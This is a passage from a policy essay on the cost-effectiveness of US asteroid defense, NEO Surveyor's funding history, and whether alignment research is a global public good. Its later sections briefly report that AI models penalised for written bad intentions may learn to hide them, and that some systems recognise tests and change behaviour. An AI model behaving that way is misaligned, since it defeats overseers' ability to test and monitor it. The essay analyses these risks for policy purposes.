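The last row of the table matters most for judging the government. Nearly all of the deaths in Chevalier's calculation come from impacts by objects of a kilometer or more, once city-destroying strikes are assigned a realistic death toll. Astronomers had found more than 90 percent of those objects by 2011, with budgets totaling at most $65 million. The $3 billion covers spending from 2015 onward, mostly on DART and NEO Surveyor. Over that time, the share found rose only to about 95 percent.

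If Chevalier's assumptions apply to the early search instead, it saved about 4,400 American lives per decade for $15,000 each. The later spending saved at most 240, for $12 million or more each. Averaging the two periods gives a figure close to Chevalier's, but the government did not pay that average price in either period.

A low price also doesn't show the most a buyer would have paid. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $10 might have paid $100, so dividing $10 by the reduction in risk doesn't tell us how much they value their life. What a buyer turned down is better evidence of their limit.

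### Finding an asteroid does not stop it

All these figures assume that finding a dangerous asteroid saves the people it would have killed. In *The Worst Case*, a philosopher's argument for much higher spending, Marks (2022) objects that a survey provides information but does not change any asteroid's path. To save lives, somebody has to deflect the asteroid or prepare people for the impact.

Newberry calculates the number of lives a survey would save by multiplying the chance that an impact is coming, the deaths it would cause, and the chance that advance warning would prevent those deaths. For an object between 1 and 10 kilometers wide, Newberry puts the chance of an impact at 1 in 5,000 per century, the deaths at 1.9 billion, and the chance that warning would prevent them at 1 in 20. With these estimates, a $600 million search would save 19,000 lives worldwide on average, at about $31,600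 each.

About 4 percent of those lives would be American, so the cost per American life is about $790,000. This is very close to Chevalier's figure, but only by coincidence, because Newberry counts a century of benefits rather than a decade and assumes that a warning will probably fail. Newberry did not calculate the 1 in 20 chance that a warning works, and uses it as a placeholder. If warnings worked half the time, the cost per life would be a tenth as much.

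Newberry also estimates that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion and save lives at $75,000 each, but this time leaves out the chance that a warning fails. Including the 1 in 20 chance that a warning works raises the cost to $1.5 million per life saved worldwide, or nearly $40 million per American life saved. The value of more searching therefore depends heavily on whether anyone could act on a warning.

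DART improved that chance mainly for smaller asteroids. A one-kilometer asteroid has about 300 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by about a three-hundredth as much. Marks argues that nuclear explosives are the only mature technology for stopping a ten-kilometer object. A comet of that size might not become visible until it was near Jupiter's orbit, less than a year before impact, and building an interceptor from scratch would take much longer. Marks wants governments to have nuclear devices ready to launch, and accepts that this would create its own dangers.

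The early search therefore covered the asteroids that could kill the most people, while DART tested a defense against asteroids that would kill far fewer. Neither is strong evidence that recent spending halved both parts of Chevalier's risk. But a warning could save lives even without a spacecraft, because governments would have years to store food or move people.

Marks reports a calculation by Jason Matheny in support of a much larger program, a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting large objects. It would cost about $4,000 for each year of life saved, compared with the $100,000 that US health programs commonly accept. The calculation assumes humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, so most of the benefit goes to people not yet born. Counting only about 40 more years for people already alive would raise the cost to around the $100,000 limit. The case for spending $20 billion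 therefore depends largely on how much taxpayers care about future generations.

### Ord's judgment that no risk is better handled

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, views the record much more favorably. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* quotes him as writing that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets".

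Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed Toby Ord about planetary defense in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Scientists didn't confirm that asteroids cause impact craters until 1960, and didn't propose that one had killed the dinosaurs until 1980. Within a few decades they had persuaded Congress to support a search and found nearly all of the largest near-Earth asteroids. The chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometers wide will hit Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord puts the chance for the next hundred years at a hundredth of that or less, because astronomers have tracked the known ones and none will hit.

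Ord and Chevalier can both be right, because Ord is judging how much of the danger remains and Chevalier is judging how much the government paid. A cheap remedy can deal with most of a danger. Ord is also comparing asteroids with other risks, which governments may have handled much worse. The asteroid risk, the best handled of these, was already tiny before anyone started searching, whereas Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics.

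Even Ord thinks the work is unfinished. Ten-kilometer comets are about as likely to hit the Earth as asteroids of that size, and they are faster and harder to detect. Ord's recommendations, listed on the EA Forum, include studying these comets and finding ways to deflect objects wider than a kilometer. These are gaps in protection against the worst impacts, while most recent money has gone toward protecting against smaller ones.

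Ord was "not that optimistic" that governments would handle other risks as well as they had handled asteroids. Asteroid researchers had been lucky, because a comet hit Jupiter and two popular films came out just as they were looking for support. One of the interviewers suggested that the search was also cheap enough for one country to take on, which fits the spending record well.

### What the government turned down

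The stronger evidence for Chevalier's view comes from the survey for 140-meter asteroids, which Congress ordered in 2005 without paying for it. The survey would have saved about 100 American lives over 20 years at a cost of $3 million to $5 million each, based on the 2003 estimates and excluding tsunamis. That is well below the $9.1 million at which agencies were valuing a life.

The government later paid far more for the same kind of protection. NEO Surveyor has received roughly $900 million and would save about 80 Americans over 20 years at best, which is about $11 million per life. These estimates are very rough, and both assume that someone would stop every asteroid found. But a government that consistently valued a life at $750,000 would have refused both purchases, and one that valued a life at $9 million would have made the first years earlier.

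Chevalier offers two explanations for low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. The erratic record fits the second explanation better. If people consistently placed a low value on preventing extinction, spending should have been low throughout, whereas officials who were not comparing costs with lives could easily reject a project that was good value and later fund an expensive one. Americans tell pollsters that they want NASA to monitor asteroids, but that gives officials little idea of how much to spend.

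The benchmark may also be unreliable for risks this small. Researchers usually derive the VSL from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, while Chevalier's estimate implies that NASA reduced each American's yearly risk by about 1 in 800,000. People who would pay $1,000 for the larger reduction might not pay $12 for the smaller one.

### The case for spending hundreds of billions

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show it. They consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these over the next decade.

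Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year program that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to reduce the chance of a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the program would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits by 7 percent a year. This reduces the benefits to $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

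Most of these choices are cautious. The paper uses a low value of life and a high discount rate, and it ignores everyone outside the United States. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. The paper supports this figure by imagining many versions of the world that fit what we know and arguing that the program would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. It suggests that the true effect is probably five times as large. But if the effect were below about 0.06 points, the program would cost more than it was worth on the paper's cautious assumptions, and the paper offers no measurement that could rule this out.

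AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion of the money, about 3 percent of the listed costs. At the same values, that spending would be worthwhile if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. That chance is very small, but it is hard to know whether any particular research project would reach it.

Shulman and Thornley also think this policy is politically realistic, because agencies already use cost-benefit analysis and the program would benefit people alive today. The asteroid record suggests that passing a cost-benefit test is not enough. The survey that NASA's Science Definition Team recommended in 2003 passed easily and still went unfunded for years.

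Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI comes to $1 billion a year, about three times NASA's current budget for planetary defense. Jones's 1 percent of GDP is about a thousand times that budget. The growth of the asteroid budget makes the smaller sum look politically possible, but it provides no example of a government spending anything close to the larger sum on a catastrophe that has not yet begun.

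## NEO Surveyor as a test of why the money came

NEO Surveyor is the largest purchase in the history of planetary defense and the one most directly tied to the 2005 Survey Act. Any explanation of the funding has to account for why NASA rejected or underfunded the telescope for years and then committed $1.6 billion to it.

Few people ever doubted the need for a telescope in space. Ground telescopes found nearly 500 objects of 140 meters or more in 2014 but only about 400 in 2024, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. At that rate the survey would take decades to finish.

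### Two failed attempts

The first attempt to fund an asteroid-hunting space telescope was private. The B612 Foundation, run by the former astronaut Ed Lu, sought donations to build one called Sentinel. By August 2015, Lu had raised about $10 million of the roughly $500 million it would cost. In the radio report *Preventing Armageddon*, Goldstein pointed out that people had paid about the same amount to see the asteroid film *Armageddon*. Alex Tabarrok, an economist Goldstein interviewed, blamed the shortfall on free-riding.

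Free-riding may not be the only reason donors held back. They may also have doubted that a small foundation could build a space telescope, or expected NASA to build one. NASA canceled its agreement with the foundation on Sentinel and then advanced a competing proposal from its own Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as NASA Watch reported.

That proposal was the Near-Earth Object Camera (NEOCam), the forerunner of NEO Surveyor. In 2015 it became one of five finalists in Discovery, a NASA competition for planetary missions. Its main goal was to find two-thirds of the 140-meter objects in four years, according to the University of Rochester's *NASA selects NEOCam for Phase 2 development* (2015). In January 2017 NASA chose two other finalists, Lucy and Psyche, at about $450 million each, and funded NEOCam for one more year of study (Cowing, *NASA Selects Two Discovery Missions to Explore Solar System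 History*, 2017).

NEOCam was designed mainly to warn people about asteroids that might hit the Earth, which made it a poor fit for Discovery, a program for answering scientific questions about the solar system. Jim Green, who ran NASA's planetary science division, said the agency had picked the winners for their science. Both winners were asteroid missions, so a lack of interest in asteroids doesn't explain NEOCam's loss, but neither is looking for objects that might hit the Earth. Lucy visits asteroids in the main belt and others that share Jupiter's orbit, and Psyche is going to a metal-rich asteroid between Mars and Jupiter.

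Green also said there would be no money for NEOCam when the extra study ended. The Space Review quoted him as saying the study would let NASA "look for the funding and see what happens within this next administration". The Survey Act's deadline was then less than four years away.

### What a separate budget line changed

NASA made planetary defense a major program line in its budget in fiscal 2018, and in 2020 it reworked NEOCam into NEO Surveyor. Because planetary defense had its own line, the telescope no longer had to compete with science missions on scientific merit, as NEOCam had done and lost.

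It did not end the competition for money, because planetary defense was still part of the planetary science division. In September 2020 NASA's auditors recommended that the agency request enough money to complete the survey, and NASA agreed. NASA then gave the project less than it had requested for fiscal 2021, which delayed the schedule. DART had been using most of the planetary defense budget and did not launch until November 2021, so the telescope may also have had to wait until DART needed less money.

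The worst cut came in the fiscal 2023 request, when the White House asked for $39.9 million for the telescope instead of the $174.2 million NASA had projected a year earlier that it would need. The White House also proposed delaying the launch by at least two years, citing budget constraints. In June 2022 the House Appropriations Committee added $55 million, for a total of $94.9 million, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *FY2023 Funding for NASA Takes Another Step Forward*.

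The National Space Society's *NSS Thanks the House Appropriations Committee for $55M to Defend Our Planet* gives the request as $49.9 million, but this appears to be a slip, since subtracting $55 million from $94.9 million leaves $39.9 million. The society also writes that the committee more than doubled the request, which is true only of the lower figure.

NEO Surveyor received $90 million for the year, more than twice the request but about half of what NASA had said it needed. The House committee's plan would have given the telescope an extra $55 million but raised planetary science as a whole by only about $40 million, so some of the telescope's increase would have had to come from other planetary missions.

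A separate budget line probably also helped by making the cut easy to see. The National Space Society and The Planetary Society wrote jointly to the committee about NEO Surveyor 12 days before the vote. They could name a project and compare its projected cost with a much smaller request. A cut inside a general research account, where the asteroid search used to sit, would have been harder to campaign against.

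Some people would take planetary defense out of NASA. David's *NASA or the Space Force* quotes the defense analyst Peter Garretson, who considers it a military job and wants the Space Force to do it. The Space Force also has a much bigger new budget than NASA. Schweickart, the former astronaut who campaigned for asteroid defense, objected that the public in other countries would not trust warnings from any nation's military. Moving the work to the Space Force might therefore solve the funding problem but cause diplomatic problems.

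### What the delay cost

In November 2022 NASA approved NEO Surveyor's final design and construction, with a new budget and launch date. The table compares them with the estimates from 18 months earlier.

| | May 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Design, construction and launch | $640 million | $1,362 million |
| Whole mission, including operations | $896–991 million | $1,595 million |
| Launch | February to June 2026 | June 2028 at the latest |

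The NASA Office of Inspector General blames the roughly $600 million increase on a funding shortage. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since the 2021 figures came before the preliminary design was finished, and spacecraft cost estimates often rise as engineers work out the details.

One part of the damage, the cost of renegotiating contracts, is easier to trace. In 2023, NASA gave the project $84 million less than it had earlier projected, so the project kept working on the telescope's instrument, the riskiest part, and put off work on the rest of the spacecraft. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory then had to renegotiate contracts with two companies, which added $136 million. Even if the contracts were the only extra cost, the delay added more than the $84 million it postponed, which NASA still had to pay later.

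The delay did much less harm to safety. By the highest recent estimate, the chance of an object 140 meters or larger hitting the Earth during a two-year delay is less than 1 in 5,000. An official trying to balance a budget could therefore postpone the telescope with little fear of being proved wrong, and the cost of the delay would fall on a later budget.

### Progress in 2026

NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor no earlier than September 2027 and has committed to launching it by June 2028. It has hired SpaceX to launch the spacecraft for about $100 million. NASA reported that by May 2026 engineers were testing the telescope and its enclosure in Utah, and the sunshade and the body of the spacecraft in Colorado. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the largest part, was ready.

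NEO Surveyor was still within its 2022 budget and schedule in July 2026, according to *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of NASA's biggest projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The project's January estimates suggested it would come in under its baseline, but GAO does not report such savings until NASA approves them.

The reserves are thin, however. The project moved $35 million from its 2026 budget to cover 2025, and managers worry that too little is left for unexpected problems in 2026 and 2027. Engineers have already had to replace parts because of faults in the detectors, and a new test chamber needed extra cleaning and then had trouble getting parts cold enough. The team also found that it may need three observations of each object, not two, to track its orbit well enough. GAO does not estimate how this would affect the survey,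 but the extra observations could slow it down.

In 2025 NASA's auditors recommended that the agency commit to stable funding for the telescope. NASA agreed, but said it also had to "maintain a balanced science portfolio". Five years earlier it had agreed to ask for enough money to finish the survey, but within two years of that agreement it proposed cutting the telescope's funding to a quarter of the projected level.

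### Which explanation fits

Dreier's view that asteroid work gets money when it serves NASA's other aims fits NEO Surveyor's history until 2022. The project served no crewed mission and was not selected for its science, and NASA repeatedly gave other projects priority. Green's plan to look for funding under the next administration also sounds as if he was waiting for an ally.

The view explains less well why NASA then committed $1.6 billion to a telescope that did nothing for its plans to return to the Moon, by then its main project for astronauts. Nearly every large spacecraft provides work somewhere, so the jobs NEO Surveyor provides in California, Utah and Colorado do little to explain why it was funded. Dreier's point that growth comes from NASA's own requests also fails for fiscal 2023, when Congress provided more than twice what the White House had asked for.

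The self-interest view correctly predicts who paid. Private donors gave Sentinel about 2 percent of what it needed. GAO lists no international partners for NEO Surveyor, whereas NASA's Roman Space Telescope, which is designed to study the wider universe, has partners in Europe and Japan. But a government buying protection at a sensible price should have chosen the asteroid telescope when it was cheaper. NASA passed over NEOCam in a competition whose winners were expected to cost about $450 million each to develop, then later agreed to pay about three times that to develop its successor, NEO Surveyor. The two sums may not cover exactly the same things, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason.

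Those early refusals support the view that governments will pay very little to prevent a catastrophe, but the White House's 2026 request does not, because it spared the telescope while proposing to cut NASA science nearly in half. Officials may have spared the telescope because it was already partly built, although the same request would have canceled other projects that were well under way, including Mars Sample Return, an Earth-observing mission with Italy, and NASA's contribution to a European Mars rover.

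GAO's review suggests one possible reason for the different treatment, which is the source of each mission's requirement. The requirements for Mars Sample Return and the Earth-observing mission came from the ten-year surveys of scientists' priorities, and the Mars rover's came from an agreement with the European Space Agency. NEO Surveyor's came from the Survey Act, so canceling it would have meant abandoning a duty that Congress had written into law. This is only one mission, though, and the law may not be what saved it. Mars Sample Return was expected to cost up to $11 billion, which is reason enough to cancel it, and some missions that came from the scientists' surveys were also spared.

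The Survey Act does not explain the timing well. NASA approved the telescope in November 2022, 17 years after Congress passed the Act and almost two years after the deadline. The law had not changed since January 2017, when NASA passed over NEOCam, so it cannot by itself explain why NASA changed its mind.

Several other things did change in those years. Planetary defense got its own budget line, DART was finished, and the scientists' survey endorsed planetary defense for the first time. In 2022 Congress passed an authorization law requiring NASA to give NEO Surveyor priority and to report every year until it had found 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger. These changes came too close together to say which mattered most.

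The Act helped mainly by giving auditors, the National Academies and members of Congress a reason to keep asking for the telescope. The House committee cited the 2005 directive and the scientists' new endorsement when it added its $55 million. In May 2025 Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, opened a hearing by pointing out how far NASA had fallen behind the Act's target.

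None of these people could make NASA fund the telescope. The agency accepted the auditors' advice and then proposed the deepest budget cut in the telescope's history. But because finding asteroids was already NASA's job, supporters only had to argue about how much money it needed to catch up.

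## Whether alignment research done by one country would protect the others

If NASA deflected an asteroid, other countries would be safe without doing anything. A new alignment method would protect nobody until developers used it, and some of those developers would be abroad.

### Barrett's types applied to AI

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's table in its essay *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016). The essay is about AI far more capable than people, and it splits the job of making such AI safe and good for everyone into several problems.

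One technical problem is how to give an AI system the right goals and keep it under control. AI Impacts argues that solving this problem, taken "in isolation", is a single-best-effort good like asteroid defense. Some governments would probably try seriously to solve it for their own sake, as long as they were not racing each other.

The remaining problems are political. A government that controlled such a system might keep the benefits for its own country or its allies. Rivals who feared this might rush to build their own systems first and neglect safety. Avoiding these outcomes takes mutual restraint, because one country cannot make up for another's lack of it. AI Impacts suggests treaties and a taboo like the one that has helped keep countries from using nuclear weapons since 1945.

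AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, but so far companies have led it. A government can require its own companies to use a safety method, but it can't require foreign companies to use it.

### A method that anyone can copy

The research itself is the part of alignment work most like asteroid defense. Nearly all the cost of a new method comes before anyone uses it. Once the method is published, a developer in another country can read how it works for free, much as any astronomer can look up an asteroid's orbit.

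*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring AI developers, uses these features to argue that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research. A company pays for all of this research itself, while its rivals share the results. The paper therefore considers public grants essential. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, likewise suggest that some technical breakthroughs could be best-shot goods. Their examples include better formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification).

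Developers also have their own reasons to want such methods, because an AI system that ignores its instructions annoys their customers. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety. If a method is cheap and improves the product, developers will probably adopt it without being asked.

However, there may be no single breakthrough to copy. Dung and Mai (2025) observe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that every alignment technique could fail under some conditions, so researchers increasingly rely on several at once. Suppose two techniques each fail one time in ten. Both will fail one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if the same conditions defeat both. Research into different techniques is therefore an aggregate effort, more like searching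 for asteroids than deflecting one.

### Four careful developers and one careless one

Even when a method is free to read about, adopting it can have drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes recent experiments in which training a model to improve on one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made it worse on others. A developer might also have to spend more on computing or release a product later. If some developers decide that these drawbacks are too great, the world's safety depends heavily on the least careful of them.

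Suppose one country has paid for an alignment method and published it. Five developers are each building a powerful AI system, four in that country and one abroad. Each system has a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe without the method and a 1 percent chance with it. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the five risks as independent. If nobody uses the method, the chance that none of the systems causes a catastrophe is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, which leaves about a 41 percent chance of catastrophe.

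| Who uses the method | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| Four developers | 14% |
| Four developers, with a method twice as good | 12% |
| Four developers, with a perfect method | 10% |
| All five developers | 5% |

The four careful developers remove about three-quarters of the risk that the method could remove, whereas in a pure weakest-link problem they would remove none. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer, and further research does little to reduce it. Persuading that developer to use the existing method would help more than making the method perfect.

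The research lowers the risk from 41 percent to 14 percent for everyone, including people in countries that did not pay for it. The country that funded it may well find the cost justified by the benefit to its own people alone. The research resembles asteroid defense in these respects, but the country cannot eliminate the remaining risk by spending more on research.

In practice, many more than five groups may have to cooperate. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and alter the models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, and warns that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. A developer abroad might apply a safety method to a model and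 publish its weights, and someone else could then undo the method's effects.

Research can reduce this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that the safeguard hardest to remove is careful filtering of a model's training data, which keeps the model from learning dangerous material. A government that wanted to protect other countries could favor methods that are cheap to adopt and hard to remove, even if a more expensive method worked better in the laboratory.

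### When one country's caution makes others bolder

Chevalier expects other countries to free-ride if the United States and other rich countries pay for alignment research. That would be unfair to the countries that paid, but it would not make anyone less safe. For the research to work as intended, foreign developers have to use its results, even if they don't pay for them.

Chevalier is more worried about costly limits on AI development. If the United States slowed its own developers, other countries might take more risk for a chance to catch up or win customers, especially those where an immediate economic gain would matter most. Asteroid defense doesn't have this problem, because no country can profit by making an asteroid impact more likely.

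An alignment method that slows down the developers who use it could have the same effect as a limit. Suppose the fifth developer in the example sees the other four slow down and hurries, doubling its own risk to 20 percent. The total risk rises from 14 percent to 23 percent, which is still much lower than the 41 percent risk if none of the developers were cautious. The fifth developer's risk would have to reach about 38 percent to cancel out the benefit of the others' caution.

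Rules that cover only some of the parties involved can even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. Suitable standards for both companies improve both safety and performance. The model is about companies in a supply chain, so it supports Chevalier's worry about countries only by analogy.

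Developers' own policies are more direct evidence that caution depends on what rivals do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that taking strong precautions regardless of what competitors do could be counterproductive, and it commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

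Under terms like these, the fifth developer in the example could add more than its own 10 percent to the total risk. If its refusal to use the method led the other four to abandon it, the risk would return to 41 percent.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development. But the Future of Life Institute points out that they would do so only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could check. No company has offered to go first, as AI Impacts would predict for a problem of mutual restraint.

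### What developers publish and what they adopt

Developers do publish safety research. In April 2025, Google DeepMind released a detailed technical plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, and OpenAI has published work on monitoring the reasoning its models write out before answering. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed that companies could share much of what they learn about safety with little or no loss of competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

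Sharing knowledge has not been enough to get developers to use it. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. Their clearest example is AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, where the science of prevention is comparatively mature, but developers have not adopted common standards and users can remove safeguards from some models. This example concerns misuse rather than alignment, but it shows that developers may fail to apply a known remedy even when the harm is obvious.

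In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded nine leading AI developers on preparing for the most extreme risks, a category that includes published safety research and internal monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The gap between the leaders and the rest is what one would expect if publishing a method did not ensure that others adopted it. However, the panel relied mainly on public information, so it could have missed a company that used good methods without saying so.

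One inexpensive practice does have support in both the United States and China. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai both told the Future of Life Institute that developers should be careful not to penalize a model for writing down bad intentions. A model trained with such penalties may learn to hide its intentions instead of giving them up. But accepting the practice doesn't seem to guarantee that a developer will follow it consistently. OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded some released models on their written reasoning, though it corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

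The leading American companies have begun to cooperate more closely. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The three plan to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A joint standard could reassure each company that its two main rivals would accept the same burdens. But these three already have the highest safety grades, and a standard that only they follow would leave out the developers most likely to be careless.

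Other countries may not follow one country's good example. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that the company's safety standards may have little effect on rivals unless the companies trust each other and cooperate, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*.

Besides setting an example, Congress could require American developers to use a method. That would cover five of the nine graded developers, including the three with the highest grades. Three of the others are Chinese and one is European, so getting them to use it would take their governments' agreement, or a method good enough that those developers wanted it anyway.

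### Protective tools that could do harm

The worry that a safety technology could make the world more dangerous also applies to asteroid defense. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it. They expected only one of the roughly 100 kilometer-sized asteroids known at the time to pass close enough each century to be redirected at the Earth. With a complete catalog of some 2,000, people might find a suitable one within a few years.

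Sagan and Ostro still supported the search because it was cheap and would show how serious the danger was, but they opposed building a deflection system in advance. The chance of a natural impact large enough to disrupt civilization in the next century was only one in a few thousand, and they thought deliberate misuse of such a system was probably more likely. A survey would probably give decades of warning, so governments could wait to build one until they found a threatening asteroid.

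Founders Pledge replies that an asteroid would make a very poor weapon. Steering an asteroid into a small target is harder than making it miss the Earth. An attack would take at least months, and other countries could see it coming and push the asteroid away again. Anyone capable of such an attack could also build cheaper weapons. This reply is convincing for the near future, though Founders Pledge accepts that the danger could grow if people settle other parts of the solar system.

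The corresponding worry about alignment research is that it makes AI more useful, so companies build more of it and deploy it sooner. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Research that removed those doubts would make agents safer and much easier to sell.

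The reply to Sagan and Ostro, that few people would have any use for an asteroid weapon, does not apply to alignment research, because almost every developer wants a more capable and obedient AI system. But the side effect is much milder than a deliberate asteroid strike, since the systems that spread would be safer than the ones they replaced.

Whether the total risk rises depends on how much safer the method makes each developer. In the earlier example, five developers without the method create a 41 percent risk. With the method, it would take about 52 developers to create as much. But if the method cut each developer's risk only from 10 percent to 8 percent, seven developers would create more risk than the original five. Alignment research could therefore increase the total risk if it makes AI far more attractive but only slightly safer.

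Guest and colleagues advise governments to support the kinds of alignment work that reduce accidents or misuse. Blomquist and colleagues try to distinguish safety work that adds little to AI's abilities, such as testing, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, from work that is hard to separate from advances in those abilities, which includes much alignment research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even the first kind carries some risk, since general software for safety research could also help developers build more capable systems.

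A government could follow something like Sagan and Ostro's advice by sharing its AI testing tools freely and being more careful with methods that also improve AI performance. It could not safely follow their advice to wait for a threat before developing a defense. Tracking an asteroid's orbit can give decades of notice, but some AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and change their behavior, so a dangerous one might pass its tests.

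## Whether a legislature could set a measurable target for alignment

Congress could require NASA to catalog 90 percent of near-Earth objects over 140 meters by 2020 because astronomers could tell whether NASA had met the target. They can count the asteroids with cataloged orbits, which anyone can recompute from public observations, and estimate how many are still missing. Nobody has found an equivalent unit for alignment. The closest substitute is a test of how an AI system behaves, but some systems behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

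### How astronomers count what they have not found

Calculating the percentage of asteroids found requires a total, and nobody can count undiscovered asteroids directly. Astronomers can estimate the total from the share of a telescope's detections that are already in the catalog. Suppose the catalog holds 11,000 asteroids of 140 meters or more, and a telescope searching part of the sky detects 400 asteroids of this size, 180 of which are already in the catalog. That is 45 percent, so the catalog probably holds about 45 percent of the whole population. Dividing 11,000 by 0.45 gives a total of about 24,400.

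This method works only if known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to detect. They are not, because dark asteroids are both more likely to be missing from the catalog and harder for the telescope to detect. Suppose half of all asteroids are bright and half are dark, and the catalog holds 65 percent of the bright ones and 25 percent of the dark ones, or 45 percent overall. If the telescope is three times as likely to detect a bright asteroid as a dark one, its 400 detections will consist of 300 bright asteroids and 100 dark ones. The catalog will already hold 195 of those bright asteroids and 25 of the dark ones, or 55 percent of the 400, so the method will overstate the catalog's completeness by 10 percentage points.

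Astronomers correct for this by simulating a large set of asteroids with realistic orbits and surfaces, and calculating which ones the telescope would have detected on the nights it was observing. If it would have detected 30 percent of the bright ones and 10 percent of the dark ones, the 300 bright detections represent 1,000 asteroids, and so do the 100 dark ones. The two groups are the same size, so the overall share found is the average of their individual shares, 65 and 25 percent, which is 45 percent again.

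Some uncertainty remains because asteroids of different sizes can look similar in visible light, as the NASA Office of Inspector General notes. An object that would be 140 meters wide if it reflected 14 percent of sunlight would be about 235 meters wide if it reflected 5 percent. Estimates of the total also differ. If astronomers have found 11,250 objects, they have found 45 percent of a population of 25,000 but 49 percent of a population of 22,800. Errors of this size don't matter much for a legal target of 90 percent.

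### How the odds for 2024 YR4 rose and then collapsed

The false alarm over the asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how astronomers can measure a single threat. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 passed 1 percent in January 2025 and peaked at 3 percent in February, according to Chevalier. By the end of that month it was close to zero.

When an asteroid is going to pass near the Earth and miss, the estimated chance of an impact usually rises and then collapses, so this pattern is not evidence of a mistake. A few weeks of observations can only narrow the asteroid's position eight years later to a long strip of space. Suppose the strip is a million kilometers long, the Earth lies in it, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 12,750 kilometers wide, so the chance of an impact is 1.3 percent. More observations shorten the strip to 425,000 kilometers, and the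 chance rises to 3 percent if the Earth is still inside it. If further observations shorten the strip to 200,000 kilometers and the Earth is outside it, the chance falls to almost zero.

As better data come in, the estimated probability of an impact rises until the data rule the impact out. If the method is sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3 percent will miss.

The notification rules also use numerical thresholds, so officials don't have to judge whether an asteroid is alarming enough to mention. Once the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1 percent, NASA had to notify the White House, Congress and the United Nations.

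### Goals that nobody could track

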